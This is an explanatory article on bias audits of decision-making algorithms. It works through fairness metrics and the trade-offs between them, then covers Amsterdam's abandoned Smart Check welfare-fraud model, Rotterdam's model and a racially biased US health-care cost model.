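# Bias audits before release: when to withhold an AI system that cannot yet be de-biased

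## What a bias audit measures and what can be decided on its results

A bias audit tests whether a system's outputs or errors differ between demographic groups, such as men and women or people of different ethnic backgrounds. Companies and public bodies audit software that sorts people, such as models that pick out welfare applications for investigation, rank job candidates, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, or match a face against a watch list. A measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors is called a disparity. The measurements alone are not enough to determine whether a disparity is unfair.

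The difficult decision comes when a system is ready for use but its developers have tried and failed to fully remove a disparity that the audit found. Someone, such as a product manager, city council, police force or hospital, then has to choose whether to use the system on people anyway. Withholding it also has a drawback, because people stay with the human staff or older procedure it would have replaced, which may have disparities of its own.

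### Four outcomes and four measures

The simplest kind of system gives a yes or no answer about each person. A welfare office, for example, might use one to flag applications that need a closer look. Each application falls into one of four categories. A true positive (TP) is a flagged application that contains a mistake, and a false positive (FP) is a flagged application that doesn't. A false negative (FN) is an application that contains a mistake but wasn't flagged, and a true negative (TN) is one that has no mistake and wasn't flagged.

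An auditor counts the four boxes separately for each group and then divides. A lot depends on what the auditor divides by. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a team of investigative journalists sets out four of the possible measures:

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | How often does the system flag members of this group? |
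| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | If a person should not be flagged, how likely is a flag anyway? |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | FP / (TP + FP) | If the system has flagged a person, how likely is the flag to be wrong? |
| False positive share | FP / everyone in the group | What part of the whole group does the system wrongly flag? |

The false positive rate and the false positive share are easy to confuse because both are based on the number of people in a group who were wrongly flagged. The rate is that number divided by the number of people in the group who should not have been flagged, and the share is the same number divided by the size of the whole group. Auditors often compare selection rates using an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, a ratio below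 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact.

In the table, a "positive" is bad news for the person assessed, as in a fraud check. In hiring, a positive is an interview or an offer, so the error that hurts an applicant is the false negative. In the *Classification* chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) call this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

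### Why the measures conflict

A developer might hope to equalise all of these measures at once. Ordinary arithmetic usually rules that out.

The argument uses three more quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who are actual cases of what the system looks for. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those cases that the system flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, which is one minus the false discovery rate.

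Now take a group of N people. It contains pN true cases, of which the system finds TPR × pN. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, because PPV is the ratio of correct flags to all flags. So the number of false positives is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

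This identity comes from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016). It holds for any system that gives yes or no answers and gets at least some of its flags right, however it works internally. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Two groups have 1,000 members each, and the base rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. In both groups, the system finds 80% of the true cases, and half of its flags are correct.

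| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
| True positives | 160 | 80 |
| False positives | 160 | 80 |
| False negatives | 40 | 20 |
| True negatives | 640 | 820 |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 160 / 800 = 20% | 80 / 900 = 8.9% |
| Selection rate | 32% | 16% |
| False positive share | 16% | 8% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. Yet among people who should not be flagged, the system flags one in five in group A and about one in eleven in group B.

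Suppose the developers respond by building a version with a 20% false positive rate in both groups that still finds 80% of the true cases. Group A's results do not change. In group B, the system now makes 180 false positives alongside its 80 true ones, so 69% of its flags there are wrong, against 50% in group A. The false positive share is now higher in group B (18%) than in group A (16%), reversing the earlier order. An auditor who looked only at false positive rates would report that the disparity had gone, but the other error measures would show a new disparity against group B.

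This is roughly what happened in the field's best-known dispute, over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. Defenders of the tool answered that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right. In the Florida data that ProPublica released, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. The false positive rates were 45% and 23% respectively, and the false negative rates were 28% and 48%. With these figures, the identity gives similar PPVs of about 62% and 59%.

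A calibrated score, where the same score means the same probability in every group, does not in general give every group the same PPV once a cut-off turns the score into a yes or no. If one group has more members far above the cut-off, its flags will be right more often. Chouldechova's 2016 argument assumed that the PPVs must be equal, but Barocas and colleagues note that calibration is typically lost when a cut-off is applied. The identity still holds, because it concerns only the yes and no answers.

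*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives the matching result for scores that have not yet gone through a cut-off. It sets three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, true cases have the same average score in both groups, and people who are not true cases also have the same average score in both groups. A short calculation shows why all three cannot generally hold when base rates differ. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its true cases and y the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, where every true case scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

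The two exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction, and neither is common where people run bias audits. For yes or no answers, prediction doesn't have to be quite perfect. PPV, TPR and FPR can all match across groups even if the system misses some cases, as long as it never makes a false positive. Barocas and colleagues prove that a single false positive brings the conflict back.

How much this matters in practice depends on how far apart the base rates are and how exact the equality has to be. If the base rates in the example were 20% and 18%, the false positive rates would be 20% and 17.6%, a gap that many organisations would accept. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) reports experiments on five real datasets in which many models came close to parity on false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV together when a small margin of error was allowed, even with a moderate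 difference in base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved an approximate version of their theorem, under which near-equality on all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two results are compatible. They differ over what counts as near, which an organisation decides when it sets its disparity limit, the largest disparity it will accept. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the trade-off as a continuous curve, provided the data contain enough information about group membership, and suggest that a small loss of calibration can sometimes allow a relatively large improvement in the balance of errors.

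The choice of measure should depend on what a mistake does to a person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a medical screening test that leads to further examination, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads. Amsterdam's officials chose the false positive share for their welfare model, to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly.

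### Where de-biasing can act

De-biasing means changing a system's data, training, target or score cut-off in order to reduce a disparity.

Before training, developers can change the data by giving more weight to some past cases than others, adding examples of a scarce group, or removing records they believe a prejudiced official produced. Deleting the protected characteristic mostly fails, because other inputs act as proxies. Barocas and colleagues give the example of browsing history, where a visit to one website is weak evidence of a person's sex, but hundreds of such signals together predict it well. Deletion can also do harm, since Benger and Ligett prove that if the remaining data carry too little information about the group, no model built on them can be equally calibrated. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when base rates differ, removing all group information from the inputs,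 both overall and within each outcome class, also removes all their predictive value.

Changes to training add a penalty for the disparity to the model's objective. One method trains a second model to infer each person's group from the first model's predictions, and penalises the first model when the second is correct. These changes require access to the training process, which buyers rarely have.

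The target is what the model learns to predict. Courts, for example, want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show only who was arrested again, which also depends on policing. If the target is a poor stand-in, equal error rates measured against it are weak evidence of fairness. Barocas and colleagues argue that where people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to suspend the use of machine learning for the task.

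Moving the score cut-off is the easiest repair, since it works on a finished model. It usually means setting a separate cut-off for each group, so the system treats people with the same score differently because of who they are, which is a common objection and in some fields a legal risk. It can also equalise false positive rates by raising one group's rate without making anyone in the other group better off. In a calculation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, with base rates of 50% and 30%, the group with the lower base rate starts with a lower false positive rate, and lowering its cut-off raises that rate to 26.9%, the same as the other group's.

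*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a starker case. A model of loan default flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the repair, the ratio was 0.97, close to perfect parity. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from under 4%, when only 20% defaulted. An auditor who saw only the ratio would have missed this increase. Narla acknowledges that part of it came from a change in what the procedure was optimising, not from enforcing parity.

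### Three meanings of "cannot yet be de-biased"

When developers report that they cannot yet de-bias a system, they may mean that no known repair works, that a repair improves results for one measure or group but worsens them for another, or that they cannot tell from the data whether a repair worked. More time helps with some of these problems much more than with others.

The claim that no known repair works depends on which repairs have been tried. Repairs have a mediocre record in general. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods on eight standard tasks and found that they improved fairness in 46% of the scenarios and made both fairness and performance worse in 25%. More recently, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared specialised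 methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven image datasets. Many of the methods did not reliably beat it, but a simple technique, training on altered copies of the images, helped consistently. When a developer reports failure, then, the specialised tools may well not work, but plain tuning might, and the developer may not have tried it.

The search can also be too narrow. Emily Black and colleagues surveyed the research in a 2023 paper, which Black and Stoyanovich reprint for students in *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*. They found that the research concentrates on the modelling step, with far less on whether to build the system at all, what it should predict, or how people use it afterwards. The paper describes an investigation, begun in 2020, of the American consumer lender Upstart. The outside investigators ruled out techniques that use race inside the model,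 for legal reasons, and tried different combinations of inputs instead. They found a less discriminatory model, with some loss of accuracy, but by then Upstart had already updated the model they were studying.

When a repair works but moves the disparity somewhere else, the dispute is over who loses by it. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods of reducing bias on 44 prediction tasks in areas such as credit, income and health. Depending on the method, the rate of favourable decisions rose by a large amount for the disadvantaged group in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and fell by a large amount for the advantaged group in 31.3% to 62.5%. The paper treats the advantaged group's loss as a problem mainly because people resist policies they see as zero-sum. Others may think that a repair is meant to reduce an unearned advantage. In a further experiment, applying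 the best method only to the disadvantaged group kept most of the benefit without the losses, but it meant treating the groups by different procedures.

A repair can also harm groups that nobody was measuring. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) reports that repairs aimed at one protected characteristic, such as sex, often reduced fairness on another, such as race, though less so when the two were positively correlated in the data. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four repairs on ten language models and similarly found that reducing bias on gender, profession, religion or race could increase it on one of the others. An audit that covers only the characteristic under repair will not detect this.

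Sometimes the data cannot show whether a repair worked. The counts in the four boxes depend on someone's judgement of the right answer, and if that judgement was prejudiced, the test is biased too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study of age discrimination in hiring by Sariola and colleagues, who had data from an experiment designed to expose such prejudice. After a repair that equalised base rates, models looked fair by the usual measures but still had a disparity of 10 percentage points once the researchers corrected the test labels. In some conditions the direction of the discrimination reversed.

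Audit results also depend on the make-up of the test set. Researchers often test repairs on sets with equal numbers from every group and outcome, which real populations do not have. When *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) moved repairs that use language models from balanced test sets to randomly drawn ones, the average gap in selection rates rose by 138%. Measurement errors can also make a successful repair look like a failure. In Narla's experiments, the repair appeared to fail in five of the 14 cases that started with a large disparity, but all five turned into improvements after a check on very small groups or on the data used to set the score cut-offs. For systems that generate text and images, *Position* (2026) argues that poor evaluation is the main obstacle, that repairs rarely give dependable improvements, and that without standard reporting nobody can see their drawbacks.

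### The possible decisions

An organisation with a disparity it has not removed has more than two options.

- Release: put the system into general use with the disparity still there.
- Release with limits: allow only some uses, places or groups, or require a person to check every flag.
- Hold back one feature: ship the product without the function that has the disparity.
- Delay: keep the system back until a repair or a new test meets a stated condition.
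- Abandon: stop development and stay with the existing process.
- Withdraw: end the use of a system that is already out.

Delay is the natural choice when the data cannot show whether a repair worked, because the organisation can collect better data, for example by running the system on real cases without acting on its answers. Delay is a weaker choice when the repair only moves the disparity. If base rates differ, another six months of engineering may shrink the trade-off by making the model more accurate, but it will not eliminate it, and somebody will still have to decide which errors matter most. Where no known repair works, delay makes sense if people are looking for one. If nobody is, the organisation has in effect abandoned the system.

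Abandoning the system does not remove the conflict between measures either, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including a caseworker's private estimate. But an office that has never counted its caseworkers' errors by group does not know how large its disparities are.

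## Amsterdam's welfare check: repaired, piloted and stopped

Amsterdam spent about four years building a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. A bias audit found a disparity, the developers corrected it, and in 2023 the city tested the repaired model on people then applying for welfare. New disparities appeared in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the model. The case is unusually well documented because Amsterdam let journalists test the model and counted the mistakes of the caseworkers whose screening the model was meant to take over.

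The Dutch national government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which it had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It had used an algorithm to help choose whom to investigate, though how large a part the algorithm played is unclear. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the joint work of three newsrooms, Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. Officials there had followed the earlier scandals and wanted to show that a city could do better.

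### What the model did

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and passes anything suspicious to the investigations department. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced, and payments may be late during the investigation. According to the city's figures, investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

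Smart Check was to take over the first step, choosing whom to investigate. It gave each application a risk score, and those above 0.56 went to the investigators. City staff still decided on the benefit. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find a real problem in more of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so a person can see how much each input raised or lowered a score. The model's 15 inputs included earlier benefit claims, income, assets, housing situation and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid obvious proxies such as postal codes.

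The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted its staff applied subjectively. The training cases were also unlike the ordinary flow of applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of them carried the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on such data will tend to score ordinary applicants too high unless someone adjusts the scores or the cut-off.

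### The choice of measure and the objections

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, so that needless investigations would fall evenly on all groups. Officials rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency and showed too little about its effect on vulnerable groups. But if that rate differs between groups, a flag is wrong more often for one group than for another, and so means different things for different people. Lighthouse Reports notes that this could count as unequal treatment.

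The false positive share was also more practical because, unlike the false positive rate, it can be calculated without knowing how many unflagged applications contain mistakes. The city does not know that number because nobody investigates most unflagged applications. The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for the city's own developers, recommends the false positive share where little is known about the people whom a system did not flag.

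The same handbook tells developers to agree on a disparity limit with the people concerned before running the audit. It says there is no widely accepted way to choose that limit, and advises against simply borrowing the American four-fifths rule.

The Participation Council, which spoke for welfare recipients, had already left the project when the handbook appeared in May 2022. It was an advisory committee of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented Smart Check to the Council in late 2021, and the developers responded to its criticism by cutting the number of inputs and removing age. But after two more meetings, the Council concluded in March 2022 that the city should stop the experiment. The City of Amsterdam lists the Council's objections: using characteristics such as year of birth was discriminatory, processing so much personal data was out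 of proportion to the few irregularities it would find, and the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

The argument about proportion rested on an estimate that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. That roughly fits the other figures, since caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and more than half of the investigations found nothing. A better audit result would not have resolved this objection, because even a model with no disparity would have used everyone's data to calculate risk scores in order to find a small number of cases.

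Three other reviewers approved the project: the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, did not approve it. The elected city council had little say because it learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

### The first test

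In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

The most detailed public figures come from an audit by Lighthouse Reports, which asked for the city's records in January 2023. Amsterdam handed over the code and several versions of the model, but data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' files. So the journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back only totals. These covered the model before and after its repair, broken down by sex, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood.

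The journalists had to trust the totals because they could not check them against the files. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own work exactly, including the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the repaired model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation and found that the results agreed in substance with the city's internal reports.

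The table compares the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last two rows are not in the audit but follow from the other rows.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate (derived) | 47% | 60% |
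| True positive rate (derived) | 44% | 59% |

Non-Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage on three of the four published measures. The exception was the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

The base rates explain the reversal. The false positive share and the false positive rate have the same numerator, so dividing the share by the rate gives the part of the group that should not have been flagged, which is 1 − p, where p is the base rate:

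- Dutch: 13.70 / 25.86 = 0.53, so p is about 47%.
- Non-Dutch: 17.68 / 43.88 = 0.40, so p is about 60%.

Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 530 should not be flagged, and the model flags 137 of them. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, only 403 should not be flagged, and the model flags 177 of them. That is why the gap in false positive rates is so much wider than the gap in false positive shares. But the non-Dutch group also contains more true cases, and the model finds a larger proportion of them, so it correctly flags 354 non-Dutch applicants compared with 209 Dutch applicants.

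If the non-Dutch base rate had also been 47%, and the model had kept the same true positive and false positive rates for that group, it would have made about 278 correct flags and 232 wrong ones per 1,000 people. The false discovery rate would have been 45.5%, higher than the Dutch rate, and all four measures would have shown bias in the same direction.

By the same arithmetic, Amsterdam could have fully met its own standard and still left a gap between the two groups' false positive rates. If the developers had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to exactly 13.70%, the false positive rate for that group would still have been 34%, against 26% for Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong in the file would have remained about a third more likely than a Dutch one to face a needless investigation.

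The base rates may not be reliable. They are much too high for ordinary applications and look more like those in the training data. They also depend on staff judgements about which applications deserved investigation. If staff applied that label more readily to non-Dutch applicants, the labelling created some of the gap between 47% and 60%, and the low false discovery rate for that group understates the share of flags that were wrong.

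### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the project would end if it could not correct the disparity. The team used reweighting, a method that changes how much each past case counts during training. It applied the method to Western and non-Western nationality and did not try to correct any other disparity.

In an invented set of 1,000 past cases, 600 concern people with a Western nationality and 400 concern people with a non-Western one. Staff labelled 270 of the Western cases (45%) and 240 of the non-Western cases (60%) as worth investigating, or 51% overall. Under the standard procedure, the developer calculates how many cases each combination of nationality group and label would contain if both groups had the overall rate of 51%, then divides that by the actual number to get the weight.

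| | Actual cases | Cases at 51% in both groups | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Western, worthy | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not worthy | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

The developer then trains the model again. A mistake on a case with a weight of 1.23 now counts more than a mistake on one with a weight of 0.85, so training does more to avoid wrongly flagging non-Western applicants who had done nothing wrong. In the weighted data the two groups have the same share of worthy cases, and inputs that act as proxies for nationality become much less predictive. Amsterdam's four weights moved in the same directions. The finished model still did not use nationality as an input, because the weights are used only during training.

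By the city's chosen standard, the repair worked. On the test data, the false positive share was now almost the same for applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

Some other disparities stayed or grew. The model wrongly flagged men as often as before. The gap in false discovery rates widened substantially because flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often in the first test, and the repair led the model to flag more people with Western nationalities and fewer with non-Western ones. When base rates differ, the theorems rule out full equality on all the measures but not every partial improvement, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the point when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed.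 In this case, though, narrowing one gap did widen the other.

Full-time parents also had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting increased the difference. Amsterdam did not know this when it went ahead, since its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. The journalists found the difference because they had asked for parenthood as a separate category.

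De Zwart had warned of something similar in a letter to city officials. He wrote that reweighting might help people with a migration background on average but still leave the model unfair to women with a migration background, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. Disparities become harder to detect as the subgroups get smaller. Officials were more reassured by the test results. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," said Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot.

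### The pilot

The pilot probably ran from April to August 2023, though sources differ on the dates. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, and the City of Amsterdam's later account gives April to August. *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gives April to July, but that text was written during the pilot, so July was only the planned end.

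The accounts also conflict over what the caseworkers were doing. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same application at the same time as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two. The procedure in the Algorithm Register explains both accounts. Every application went through Smart Check. If the model flagged it, an enforcement officer checked whether it deserved an investigation, and if so another officer carried one out. If the model did not flag it, income support staff handled it as usual and could still refer it for investigation.

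People reviewed the applications after the model had given its answer, and no second group of caseworkers screened the same files independently. This limits what the results can show. The officers who judged whether a flag was right could see that the model had raised it, so they may have leaned towards agreeing, although the city gave them training and instructions to guard against this. Mistakes in unflagged applications came to light only if someone happened to refer the file.

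Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 applications, and the disparities the city had been watching reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often than those without.

Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal. Reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality because ordinary applicants in the pilot differed from the past cases the developers had used to set the weights. But that would not easily explain the change between men and women, since the developers had not reweighted for sex and the repaired model still flagged too many men in the earlier test data. Something else must have differed between the test and the pilot, perhaps the mix of applicants or how officers judged the flags. With this number of applications, chance could also have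 played a part.

The model also performed poorly at its main job. According to Lighthouse Reports, it mostly led to more investigations, and its flags were barely more likely to uncover a problem than caseworkers' suspicions had been. The extra flags probably came from the score cut-off of 0.56, which may suit data in which half the cases merit investigation but is too low for a population in which few do. Raising the cut-off would have been simple and would have reduced investigations, but it would not necessarily have removed the disparities.

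In its summary of the final evaluation, the City of Amsterdam wrote that the model "appeared to perform better" than the old method and produced fewer false positives. This contradicts the journalists' account, and the summary gives no figures. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published the totals behind it. However, caseworkers did not screen the same files, so both the city and the journalists were comparing the pilot with results from another period.

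### Why the city stopped

The City of Amsterdam calls the same evaluation's bias analysis inconclusive because the evaluators could not determine whether the model had a discriminatory effect. According to De Koning, the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

He and others on the team still wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. De Zwart advised against this in early November 2023. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. He also doubted whether AI belonged in decisions about such vulnerable people.

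Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. According to the City of Amsterdam's account, he did so because Smart Check could not meet the condition of preventing unintended discrimination "with certainty". A system can fail that condition much more easily than it can be shown to discriminate. The account mentions no numerical limit on disparity. Taken literally, the condition was impossible to meet even with another year of data, because no statistical test gives certainty.

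Another year could still have shown how large the disparities were and whether they lasted. The team was uneasy about continuing while flags had real consequences for people, but the city had already avoided this problem in 2022 by having staff re-examine flagged applications without acting on the results. It could have run Smart Check in the background in the same way while caseworkers independently screened the same files. This would have meant more work for staff but supplied the comparison that the pilot lacked. It would also have been politically difficult, and Groot Wissink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias.

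The end date also varies between sources. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the city's shelving of the project to the fall of 2024, nearly a year after the reporting began. That is almost certainly a slip for 2023, since the reporting began in January 2023. The Algorithm Register lists September 2023 as the end of Smart Check's use. The alderman's decision followed that November, and council members formally agreed to it on 17 April 2024, after an evaluation meeting in February and a technical session in March. The city's page places the February meeting in 2023, before the pilot had started, which must also be a mistake.

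The city put the cost of Smart Check at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's work. The first figure is an estimate because the staff who built the system belonged to several existing teams. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, recalled discussing with a colleague what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff for personal contact with residents.

### Back to the caseworkers

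After Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, caseworkers again decided which applications to investigate. While developing the model, the city had measured caseworkers' past errors by identifying the people they had flagged who turned out to have nothing wrong, then comparing groups. Caseworkers had wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

Few organisations run this check before they introduce a model, and without it the first test would have been hard to interpret. The check showed that the original model did not simply copy the caseworkers' errors, since it disadvantaged men and non-Dutch applicants instead. It also showed that the disparities in the 2023 pilot, against women and Dutch nationals, ran in the same direction as those of the existing process.

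Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept. He told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that stopping was "a bit like no decision", because the process the city returned to has its own biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the Council had always maintained this. The Council's members had never seen it as an argument for the model.

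The city has done less to correct bias among its caseworkers than it did to correct bias in Smart Check. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the council from 2024, describes the safeguards in place. A second person checks every decision on an application, and staff can take courses on dealing with differences between people. Groot Wassink, in whose name the letter is written, concedes that the city cannot prevent bias because everyone has some, a justification he had not accepted for the model.

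Complaints give little idea of the scale of the problem. Between 2021 and 2023, the city received 301 complaints about how staff had treated people, but it does not sort them by type. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their subject description.

The letter's proposal to pilot random checks is more useful. Investigators normally see only the cases that somebody found suspicious, so the city has no reliable count of the mistakes among everyone else. If it also investigates a random sample, it can estimate the rate of mistakes in each group and see which groups caseworkers investigate too often and which they overlook. The sample would also have been valuable for training and testing Smart Check.

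### Rotterdam's unused test

Rotterdam used a welfare model on real people from 2017 to 2021 with much less checking. The model ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud and picked an average of about 1,000 a year for investigation. It had 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. By the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random.

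Rotterdam's developers had written a script to test whether the model put too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status in the highest-risk tenth, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it. Rotterdam also said that it had suspended the model in 2021 after internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove. Both statements may be true if the assessments came late and used other methods, but the city would still have used the model to select people for investigation for about four years before acting on any such result.

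The journalists ran their own tests. In one, they made two copies of the data, set everyone's sex to male in the first and female in the second, and compared the scores. They found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke little Dutch. But they had no records of who in each group had broken the rules, so they could compare how often the model flagged people in each group but not how often it was wrong.

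## Health care models: when a repair exists and when it does not carry over

Amsterdam's developers reweighted their training data but kept the same target. In the United States, researchers traced a racial disparity in a health care model to its target and showed that a different target would remove much of the disparity. Hospitals used the model to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. A high score benefits the patient, so the harmful error is leaving out someone who needs the help.

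### Cost as a stand-in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The study had access to the model's inputs, scores and prediction target, and to the patients' later health, data that outside auditors rarely get. The model used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

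The audit found little racial bias when the researchers compared the scores with spending, but it did find bias when they compared them with illness. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score. But the Black patients were sicker. At the score cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score.

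Both results can hold because, among equally ill patients, annual spending was about $1,800 lower for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and lower trust in doctors. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs. An auditor who checked only how accurately this model predicted spending would have approved it.

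The paper's best-known figure, that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that involved no new model. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next two patients in line were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only estimate, and it never brought in a sick White patient from below the cut-off. The 46.5% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, wrongly attribute the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

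The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their target. The gains were smaller but still large. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
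| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients compared with predicting total cost. It was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme partly to save money. Diagnosed conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

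The researchers took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tested a version that predicted a combination of health and cost but kept the existing inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to include such improvements in a later version of the product. The 84% reduction is therefore a test result and does not measure what patients later received.

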